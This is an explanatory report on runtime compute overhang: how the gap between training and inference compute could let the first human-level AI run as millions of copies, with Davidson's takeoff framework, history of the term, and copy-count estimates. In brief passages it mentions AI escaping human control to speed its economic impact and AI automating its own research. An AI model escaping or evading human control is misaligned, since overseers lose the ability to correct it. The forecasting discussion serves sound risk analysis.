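# Runtime compute overhang: would low training requirements make advanced AI both early and abrupt?

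## Training an AI, running it, and the speed of takeoff

Runtime compute overhang, a term from forecasting, means that the hardware for running very many copies of an AI already exists when someone first trains it. It can arise because training a large model today uses many thousands of chips for months, while running one copy of the finished model takes only a few dozen. When training ends, the owner can use the same chips to run the model. If that model were the first that could do the work of a human professional, a very large AI workforce might be available as soon as it was trained.

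Forecasters disagree about how likely this is, and much of the disagreement is arithmetic. Following it takes a handful of terms.

### Counting computation

Computers do most scientific arithmetic in a number format called floating point. One addition or multiplication in that format is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Researchers sometimes express a total as a speed held for a period of time. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for example, uses the petaflop-day, which is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, do much of the arithmetic behind AI.

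The models in question are mostly large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and there are often billions or trillions of them. Software splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might become "un", "believe" and "able".

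During training, the model processes a long stream of text and predicts the next token at each point. Software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error. Running the model, also called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged. The model computes new tokens from the user's tokens, with no backward step.

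That missing step explains the difference in cost per token. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the standard accounting that *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) sets out, and training takes about three times as much. The total number of operations that go into training a model is its training compute, written T, and a good approximation is:

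T ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Chinchilla, for example, is a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*), so T was about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand machines, each sustaining a petaflop per second, would need about a week to train it. Running the model takes about 140 billion FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, which is fast for text, that is 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than one per cent of the capacity of one of those machines.

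Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the model, so only the active parameters enter the formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such model, V4-Pro, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any given token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formulas, training it took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 16 times as much as Chinchilla, and running it takes 98 billion FLOP per token, which is less than Chinchilla needs. These figures are rough because they ignore the extra work that very long inputs cause and cover only the main stage of training on text, to which DeepSeek added reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

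### One training run, many copies

The largest training runs are bigger still, and probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A run of that size spread over a hundred days needs hardware that sustains about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Chips never sustain their rated speed, so the developer needs hardware rated for more than that. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the sustained speed at 40% to 70% of the rated speed for leading models, and describes runs that use hundreds of thousands of GPUs for several months.

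A developer pays to train a model only once, because the result is a file of parameters that can be copied for almost nothing. Every new surgeon needs a decade or so of education, but each new copy of a trained model needs no further training. The research group Epoch AI concludes that a company can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person, because every copy shares the benefit. Epoch AI's rough figures are tens of thousands of GPUs to train a leading model and a few dozen to run each instance.

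In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes to find out how a developer should divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. Their model Chinchilla, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same training compute. "About 20 tokens per parameter" became known as the Chinchilla rule, but developers have since moved far from it and now train smaller models on far more text.

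The rule minimises the cost of training, but companies also pay to run their models. Meta's Llama 2 7B had about 290 training tokens per parameter and Google's Gemma 2 9B about 890, going by the token counts in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reached 4,500, based on the figures in *UberWeb* (2026). Qwen3-8B took nearly three times as much training compute as Chinchilla, but it uses about a ninth as much compute for each token it produces. Mixture-of-experts models can appear to follow the rule when all their parameters are counted, as with V4-Pro, which has about 21 tokens per parameter. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) argues for counting only the active parameters, because they govern the computation, and finds roughly 480 to 700 tokens per active parameter in three recent open models. Part of that rise comes from the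 mixture-of-experts design, which favours more text per active parameter, but Apte judges the ratios too high for that to be the whole explanation. The rest comes from developers trying to save money, since they pay the extra training cost once and the running cost on every token served.

This matters for the overhang because it widens the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. If training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running takes 2, a training run uses as much compute as running the finished model on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. That is about 4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla. By the same rule of thumb, it is about 135 trillion for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which DeepSeek trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

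### AGI, full automation and two kinds of takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Tom Davidson, who studied the pace of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives one that suits questions about hardware. His *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or many narrow ones working together. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows to use the AI, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority.

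That definition doesn't depend on how many copies exist. Suppose a company trains a system that can do everything an accountant does, but each copy ties up an entire data centre. The system would meet the accounting part of the definition, yet almost every accountant would still be at work because there are far too few data centres to replace them. Davidson therefore treats full automation as a separate milestone, reached when AI could readily *automate* all cognitive tasks. This requires both a capable enough system and enough hardware to run the copies needed to replace everyone now doing those tasks.

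In Davidson's 2023 simulations, a shortage of hardware for running copies of AI systems rarely held automation back. Since then, reasoning systems have become mainstream. They use extra computation on each problem to work through intermediate steps before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence, notes that their results improve as they use more. Reproducing a professional's day of work may therefore take much more computation than it seemed to in 2023, so the distinction between AGI and full automation matters more now.

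Takeoff is the passage from AI with a modest economic role to AI that could take over all cognitive work. Davidson measures its speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The 20% is, by Davidson's own account, fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might be met by a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the transformation might already be under way. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. (Other writers use the word differently. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond it.)

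The word "could" makes this a measure of capabilities. Davidson uses a separate term, impact takeoff, for how fast AI actually changes the economy. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that capabilities would go from 20% to 100% in about three years, but that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI reliably did what people wanted. Deployment would be slower because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and people will be slow to hand over decisions. Davidson also described how impact could come faster. A company might keep its best systems for its own research and then release far stronger ones all at once, or AI that escaped human control might overcome these obstacles.

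Idle hardware affects capability takeoff and impact takeoff differently. Davidson's capability measure already includes the hardware condition, so abundant chips can directly bring forward the 100% milestone. The number of copies the hardware could run only sets an upper limit on AI's impact.

### Effective compute

Hardware accounts for only part of the gap between 20% and 100%. Researchers also keep finding better training methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Davidson combines the two into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

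Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later it uses three times as many FLOP, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given performance with a quarter of the computation. The new run uses 3 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP, but matching its performance with the old methods would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, although physical compute has only tripled.

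The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the computation used in the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, while training methods become two to six times more efficient each year. Over four years, those efficiency gains would compound to roughly 16-fold to 1,300-fold. Combined with the growth in computation, they would raise the effective compute of the largest run between 2,000-fold and 160,000-fold. The range is wide because the rate of efficiency improvement is so uncertain.

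The training requirement for full automation is the effective compute needed to train AGI, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson measures it in FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. The median guess in the 2023 report was 10³⁶. Because some people thought that was too high, Davidson also ran the model with a median of 10³¹, so two defensible guesses differ by a factor of 100,000.

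The concept of a training requirement assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. If AGI depends on a discovery that scaling cannot replace, then no amount would have been enough, and more data on chips cannot fix that problem. Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast that Davidson built on, assigned some probability to this case. Davidson's model also leaves out training data, which could turn out to be scarcer than chips.

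If the training requirement does exist as a single number, it seems to matter a great deal. When Davidson varied each input to the takeoff model in turn, the training requirement affected takeoff speed more than any other. It also sets the date, since AGI arrives when the effective compute of the largest training run reaches it. And it appears to determine how many AIs can work on the first day, because the computers that have just finished training the AI can start running copies of it. Would a low training requirement therefore bring human-level AI both soon and in enormous numbers at once?

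## Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI use "overhang" for at least three situations, and the answer to this report's question depends partly on which one they mean. In all of them, existing hardware could suddenly deliver much more than it has so far. Only one concerns how many copies of a new AI could start work at once.

The size of a runtime compute overhang is the number of copies of a capable AI that existing hardware could run when someone first trains one.

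A training overhang exists if developers could quickly train a model with far more compute than they have been using. The standard example is a pause in which governments ban or cap large training runs for some years, manufacturers keep making more and better chips, and then the restriction ends. The size of the overhang is the ratio of the largest run developers could now do to the largest they have done, usually given in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

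An algorithmic overhang exists if the first AGI uses its hardware inefficiently, so that better algorithms could soon get far more out of the same chips. Its size is the factor by which better software alone would multiply those chips' output.

Any one of these overhangs can be large while the others are negligible. Suppose a company trains the first AGI on 200,000 chips, the biggest cluster anyone could afford. No law has restricted training, so no larger run has been held back, and the company's algorithms are already close to the best possible. Each copy needs 20 chips, so on the day training ends, the company can run 10,000 copies on that cluster alone. The runtime compute overhang is large, and the training and algorithmic overhangs are negligible.

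Now suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP for eight years while chips get cheaper. When the cap lapses, companies can afford 10²⁸ FLOP, and one of them trains the first AGI within months. The algorithms are again close to the best possible, but this AI searches through an enormous number of possible answers to every question, so a single copy uses most of the world's AI chips. Despite a thousandfold training overhang, there is only enough compute to run one copy.

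In a third case, the overhang is purely algorithmic. There is no cap, and a laboratory builds the first AGI with inefficient code and the biggest training run it can afford. One copy needs nearly all the hardware the laboratory could buy or rent. A year later, its researchers find a way to do the same work with a thousandth of the computation, so the same chips can run a thousand copies.

Like the company with 200,000 chips, the laboratory ends up with many copies, but only after a year of research. With a runtime compute overhang, the owner needs no research and only has to copy a file and start the machines.

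### An argument from 2010

The runtime meaning grew out of a dispute about when human-level AI would arrive. Several researchers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, had based forecasts on the growth of computing power. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the reasoning they had in common:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power greater than the human brain's will become cheap within several decades.
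2. Once such power is cheap, someone will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford, summarised the pair's response in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). ("Singularity" here means explosive growth in machine intelligence, which might begin once AI is good enough to improve AI.) Sandberg found the first premise plausible. Critics usually attacked the second, because having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to program an AI. The historical record partly supported them. Better hardware had brought big improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. But since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg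 suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

Shulman and Sandberg then worked out what each side of the dispute should expect. They assumed that an AI's effective intelligence grows with the hardware it runs on, since more hardware lets it think faster, be larger or run as more copies. More effective intelligence at the start would make the explosion bigger and faster.

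If hardware is the bottleneck, someone will build human-level AI as soon as a project can afford a big enough machine. That machine will be close to the limit of what the project can pay for, so little computing power will be left for further copies, and growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it has become good enough. When someone finds the right software, the owner will have far more computing power than one AI needs and can run many copies immediately. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".

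Suppose, for illustration, that a machine able to run one human-level AI costs $1 billion today, and that the price of computing halves every two years. A $1 billion project could run one AI if the software were ready today. If the software took another 20 years to find, the price would have halved ten times, so the same budget could run 1,024 AIs as soon as the software was ready.

So people who are optimistic about software should expect an early singularity that starts gradually, at about the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth. The sharp version seemed more dangerous because society would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever moved first would have a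 large advantage. Sandberg raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to.

This argument rests almost entirely on how much hardware it takes to *run* an AI. Modern models take far more hardware to train than to run, and the argument leaves out this gap, which was natural in 2010. Hardware can be the bottleneck until training ends and stop being one immediately afterward. Shulman and Sandberg's link between an early arrival and a gentle start therefore doesn't automatically carry over to AI trained this way.

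### How the idea spread

Anna Salamon (2011), Shulman's colleague at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AIs "at far more than human speeds" by the time someone has designed them. She listed the ease of copying software as a separate reason to expect a rapid transition. In a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon used "computing overhang" to mean the cheap computing power that might already be available when the software arrived.

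The idea reached a much larger audience through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, whose takeoff begins at human-level AI, proposed a simple relation for its speed:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Hardware matters mostly through its effect on recalcitrance. If a project can make its AI many times more powerful just by buying more machines, recalcitrance is low, and it is lower still if the machines already exist. Bostrom's hardware overhang is the case where enough computing power is already available to run vast numbers of copies at great speed when someone creates human-level software.

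The same chapter contains an early version of the algorithmic meaning. Bostrom considered whole brain emulation, the scanning of a human brain in detail and its simulation on a computer. If computing power were abundant and scanning were the last obstacle, developers might have paid little attention to efficiency, leaving easy improvements for later. Both overhangs, spare computing power and inefficient code, could then exist together.

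In *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, one participant objected to this. If more hardware is cheap and useful, the developers would presumably have been using it already, while their AI was still below human level.

This is a good objection to the idea of idle hardware, but it is weaker against a surplus that training itself creates. In that case, the developers have been using their hardware as hard as they could to train the model, and other companies have been using theirs to run weaker models. The hardware doesn't have to be idle beforehand, as long as it can be switched to the new AI.

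The most widely quoted definition of "overhang" comes from *Hardware overhang*, a 2018 reference page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. The owners can then repurpose the hardware, so once there is one powerful AI, there are probably a great many. The definition doesn't specify why there is so much hardware, so it covers both Shulman and Sandberg's late insight and a model that took a lot of compute to train but takes little to run.

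AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which developers produce the software before the hardware to run it has become cheap. The first powerful AI would then be very expensive and would stay rare for a while, so people would have some time to see what it could do before there were millions of copies.

### Chess on old computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, an expensive supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a single machine, and home computers didn't reach the same standard until about 2006.

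Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) examines how much of that delay was due to software. Hippke tested how well Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played on the computers of Deep Blue's time. Stockfish chooses a move by searching through many possible future positions, so letting it examine fewer positions imitates a slower computer. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slowed-down versions of itself, along with some older programs, to estimate its strength at each speed in Elo, the chess rating system.

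Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 with roughly the power of a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Better software would therefore have let an ordinary desktop computer play at world-champion level three years before Deep Blue's victory. Hippke estimated the gain from better algorithms at two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

A year later, Hippke repeated the exercise in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old machines. The date moved from 1994 to 1997, which reduced the gap between what home computers did and what they could have done from roughly 15 years on the earlier chart to about ten. Cutting computation by a factor of 128 lowered Stockfish's rating from 3,302 to 2,977, which is still above Kasparov's. The rating fell much faster when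 little computation remained, and one of the last halvings lowered it by 335 points, compared with 14 for the first.

This algorithmic overhang also helps illustrate the runtime kind. If someone had released Stockfish 8 to the public in 1997, every good home computer could have become a champion-level player as fast as people could copy the program. Programmers instead took about two decades to find those improvements, and chess computers got stronger fairly steadily over that time. A large algorithmic overhang doesn't have to produce a jump if people use it up slowly.

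It is also unclear whether anyone could have used this overhang in the 1990s. Developers test changes to Stockfish by playing thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of computing power, so they may have needed later computers to discover what the earlier ones could do. Hippke's experiment measures how well the finished program runs on slow machines, but doesn't show how anyone could have developed it on them.

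The figure of two to three orders of magnitude doesn't transfer easily to AI in general. Chess has fixed rules and a precise score, and Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, has little in common with a language model. When Hippke tried Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, it performed worse on old hardware and needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. Large networks may not fit into an old computer's memory. Stockfish 8 also wasn't produced by a huge training run, so the experiment gives no information about the gap between training and running compute, which is the main source of a runtime compute overhang today.

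Some current estimates of the algorithmic overhang for AI are much larger. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would remain once AI had automated AI research. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. The range is an input to a simulation, and nobody has measured it as Hippke measured chess. Forethought also gives a different source for the speed, arguing in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI systems doing the research might improve one another fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. The many copies would then be the researchers who use up the algorithmic overhang.

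### Pauses, and a quarrel over the word

By 2023 people were using "overhang" mostly in arguments about whether to pause AI development. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, defined it as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by scaling up training. Stein-Perlman argued that a cap on training compute leads to a later jump only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been. Stein-Perlman thought full catch-up unlikely, because developers learn from each run how to do a larger one and because revenue from better models pays for further progress.

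For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose very quickly, though it never quite returned to its old trend. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, and during and after the war engineers developed aircraft jet engines that record-breaking cars could later use. Heninger suggested that bans seldom end cleanly, that investors and talented people leave a field during a ban, and that a ban on AI progress would also slow the improvement of chips, since AI is one of their main markets.

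These reasons to doubt a large training overhang don't apply to a runtime compute overhang, which doesn't require a ban.

Yet the two often appear in the same debate. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an argument that some people worried about AI used to make for developing it as fast as possible. They argued that if the smartest AIs always needed nearly all the world's hardware to run, no single breakthrough could release thousands of powerful AIs at once, so change would at least be gradual. The page rejects this as "suicidal" because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such AIs safe. Racing ahead also doesn't use up the surplus hardware as long as a model takes far less hardware to run than to train, because every new training run leaves behind a cluster that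 can run many copies.

"A pause would create an overhang" might mean that training would leap forward when the pause ends, or that more hardware would be available to run copies of whatever model comes next. These claims need different evidence. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that people who use such arguments often leave their conclusion vague too. They might mean that a pause would do net harm, or only that it would help less than one might think.

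The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* argues that the term has no agreed definition and that using it without explanation will mislead many readers. Its writer asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got a variety of answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer considered this useless as a definition because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the statement means nothing unless the methods are specified. The post suggests the training meaning as a standard definition, but mainly advises avoiding the term or defining it every time.

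In the comments, one reader proposed separating a "pre-AGI" overhang, in which someone finds an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs have reached the largest possible size, from a "post-AGI" overhang, the room for better algorithms after the first AGI. Neither is the runtime meaning. Another reader listed seven things the term could mean, the last of which was the difference between the compute needed to build an AI and the compute needed to run it.

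Even a single source or organisation may use more than one meaning. AI Impacts uses the runtime meaning on its reference page and the training meaning on its blog. Hippke's first chess post defines hardware overhang as having enough compute but poor algorithms, then explains its importance using the runtime meaning, that AGI might be expensive to build and cheap to run. In 2024 *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* adopted the definition on the AI Impacts reference page as the closest match to the original use, and applied it to language models. This may seem to contradict Heninger's "no good examples", but the two pieces use different meanings of "overhang".

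From here on, "overhang" on its own means a runtime compute overhang. By definition, this requires enough hardware to run "very many" copies, but nobody has set an official threshold. A few hundred copies would add modestly to a large company's staff, while tens of millions would outnumber the workforce of most countries.

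## How many copies the training computers can run

The number of copies comes from one division. A training run that uses T operations over d seconds needs computers that sustain T ÷ d operations per second. When training ends, those computers can put the same speed into running the finished model. If one copy needs r FLOP/s to work at the pace of a human professional, the number of copies, N, is:

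N = T / (d × r)

The running requirement r is the FLOP the model needs for each token times the tokens per second a copy must produce to keep up with a person. Chinchilla's training used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which comes to 5.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s when spread over 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. At 140 billion FLOP per token, a copy that writes 10 tokens a second needs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the training computers could run about 42,000 copies. Chinchilla can't do a professional's job, so these copies are streams of text and can't be counted as workers.

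A longer run with the same T needs a smaller cluster, which can run fewer copies. In practice, the length of the run, d, varies much less than T or r. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 35 days and GPT-4 for 95, according to *Counting AGIs*, a project by Stewart Hunter and Taylor from a 2024 course on AI governance. At the time, no company had trained a leading model for more than 180 days, since taking too long risks releasing a model that is already out of date. Most forecasters use 100 to 120 days.

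### GPT-4, step by step

Davidson did the sum for a training run the size of GPT-4's in a spreadsheet, with help from the researcher Lukas Finnveden:

1. Training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Running the model takes 1.5 FLOP per parameter per token, and training takes three times that. The model sees 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and a further multiplier of 1.5 covers "horizon length". With p parameters, T = 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20 × p² = 135p², so p is about 4.7 × 10¹¹.
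3. Each token the finished model produces takes 1.5 × 4.7 × 10¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
4. Training lasted 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster sustained 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
5. Dividing that speed by the cost per token gives about 4.2 million tokens per second.
6. At 10 tokens per second each, the cluster can run about 420,000 copies.

Horizon length, a term from Bio Anchors, is how much work a model has to do before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run month-long projects may get none until the project ends. Longer horizons increase the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it, so developers can run more copies on the training computers.

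Davidson's published figure for GPT-4, however, is 300,000. According to Stewart Hunter and Taylor, it assumes the standard 2 FLOP per parameter and a model of about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, the size the Chinchilla rule gives without a horizon multiplier (T = 120p²). Each token then takes 10¹² FLOP, so the cluster produces 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Dropping the horizon multiplier lowers the count by 18%, and the higher FLOP per parameter lowers it by another 13%.

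### Why 100 times the training gives 10 times the copies

With the standard costs of 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 FLOP for each token produced, the number of parameters cancels out. If D is the number of training tokens and s is the number of tokens per second that each copy produces:

N = (6 × p × D) / (d × 2 × p × s) = 3D / (d × s)

Doubling a model's size doubles the compute needed both to train it on the same text and to run it, so a cluster large enough to train it in the same time can run the same number of copies as before. That number rises only if the model is trained on more text, the training run is shorter, or each copy is assumed to work more slowly.

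A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule and has 100 times more compute will use 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as much text. N depends only on the amount of text, so it rises tenfold. In general, N grows with the square root of T. With the spreadsheet's settings, a cluster that does a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP can then run about 7.7 million copies, and 10³⁰ FLOP gives 77 million. Davidson used the same scaling in an interview to project 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, assuming that each would have 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data of the one before.

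The square root follows from the rule, so developers who divide their compute differently get a different result. If they put all the extra compute into parameters, the number of copies doesn't grow. If they keep the model the same size and use the extra compute to train on more text, the number grows in proportion to T, so 100 times the training compute gives 100 times the copies.

Recent models are closer to that last case. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. If the run lasted 10⁷ seconds, then by the formula its training cluster could run about 990,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. That is more than three times Davidson's published figure for GPT-4, and V4-Pro used about a third as much training compute.

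Better algorithms raise N only if they cut the compute needed to run a model by a larger factor than the compute needed to train it. If a new method halves both, the company can train the same model on half the hardware, and that hardware can run as many copies as the full cluster could before. Stewart Hunter and Taylor assume for most of their estimates that training and running efficiency improve at the same rate, partly because leading companies seem to divide their compute about evenly between training and running.

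### Four estimates for human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2022 that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that went into it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His estimate of the computing power each copy needs is based on the human brain. For example, 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each.

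Davidson's spreadsheet gives 77 million copies for a run of that size, and two assumptions explain the difference from Karnofsky's estimate. The spreadsheet assumes that each copy needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 13 times as much as Karnofsky assumes. But Karnofsky spreads the computation over a year, whereas Davidson assumes the copies use it at the rate of a four-month training run, which allows about three times as many copies at once.

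Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a higher estimate in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*: perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon working at more than 10 times human speed. Davidson expected the cost per token to rise as models grew, but Aschenbrenner expected it to stay flat, because OpenAI's prices had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner also set a lower standard for keeping up with a person, 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's 10 a second. Applying this slower standard alone raises the number of GPT-4 copies from 300,000 to 1.8 million. A cluster 100 times as fast could then run 180 million copies if the cost per token stays flat, or 18 million if it follows the Chinchilla rule.

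The evidence since then favours flat costs per token. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in a piece for Epoch AI called *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, put GPT-5 at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Davidson's figure for GPT-4 was a trillion, and GPT-5 was supposed to cost 10 times more. (Reasoning systems can still cost more per task, since they use more tokens.)

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, showed less of his calculation in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024. He expected the resources used to train a powerful AI to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of workers at human speed, so his estimate largely agrees with Aschenbrenner's, though his headline number is smaller because it counts fast copies.

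### Five methods for one year

Stewart Hunter and Taylor tried several methods on the same question, which makes it easier to see what each assumption does. They took Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training run possible before 2030, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and spread it over 100 days. That requires hardware that sustains 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. With their inputs and a standard of 10 tokens a second, four of the methods give these counts for 2030:

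| How the method sets the cost of running one copy | Copies |
|---|---|
| Training and running costs keep the ratio they had for GPT-3 | 10,000 |
| A copy needs as much computation as a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 23 million |
| A chip's output falls in proportion to the size of the model | 26 million |
| Cost per token stays where it was for GPT-4 | 8.6 billion |

The counts differ by a factor of nearly a million, almost entirely because they assume different amounts of compute per token. The lowest count assumes that all the extra training compute goes into parameters, which implies a model that needs 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per token, about 200,000 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4. Stewart Hunter and Taylor call this their least appealing method, and no evidence from recent models supports it. The highest count scales up from the 9 million tokens a second that ChatGPT may have been producing in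 2024, which they derived from an industry estimate of daily users, questions per user and answer length. It assumes that compute per token stays flat while training compute grows 10,000-fold. That is a demanding assumption, and developers would have to find an enormous amount of useful text or other training data.

The row that uses chip speeds starts from an estimate that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, can produce 256 tokens per second when running GPT-4. With a model that has 100 times the parameters, it would produce 2.56 tokens per second. A leading company might have the equivalent of 102 million H100s in 2030, which could produce 261 million tokens per second with the larger model. Better memory in future chips could more than triple that.

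Their fifth method adjusts the other four for the quality of the tokens. If a model needs 1,000 tokens where a person would need one, its "capabilities per token" are 0.001 and the count falls a thousandfold, so the 23 million brain-sized copies would do the work of 23,000 people. Their formula divides by this factor, which would give a worse model a higher count, but their worked example shows that they meant to multiply. They also give GPT-4's ratio as 59.7 billion to 1, but their own inputs, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training and 3.5 × 10¹² per token, make it about 6 trillion to 1.

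The average of all the estimates, across all the years considered, is 2.8 billion copies. Without the ten highest and the ten lowest, it is 61 million. Because a few large numbers can move the average that far, it isn't much use. The paper's own summary, tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies, better shows how uncertain the estimates are.

### What counts as one worker

All of these counts depend on how much a model must do to match one person, and there are at least three ways to set that standard.

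The simplest is to count words. People type about 0.9 words a second and read about 4. Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute is 1.25 words a second, and Denain and colleagues use 380 words a minute for silent thought, which is 6.3 a second or a little over 8 tokens. Davidson's 10 tokens a second is a deliberately high estimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks. Between typing speed and Davidson's standard, the number of copies changes by a factor of about eight. (In another version of the spreadsheet, Davidson counted 346 million copies after a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, but at one token per second. At 10 it would be 35 million.)

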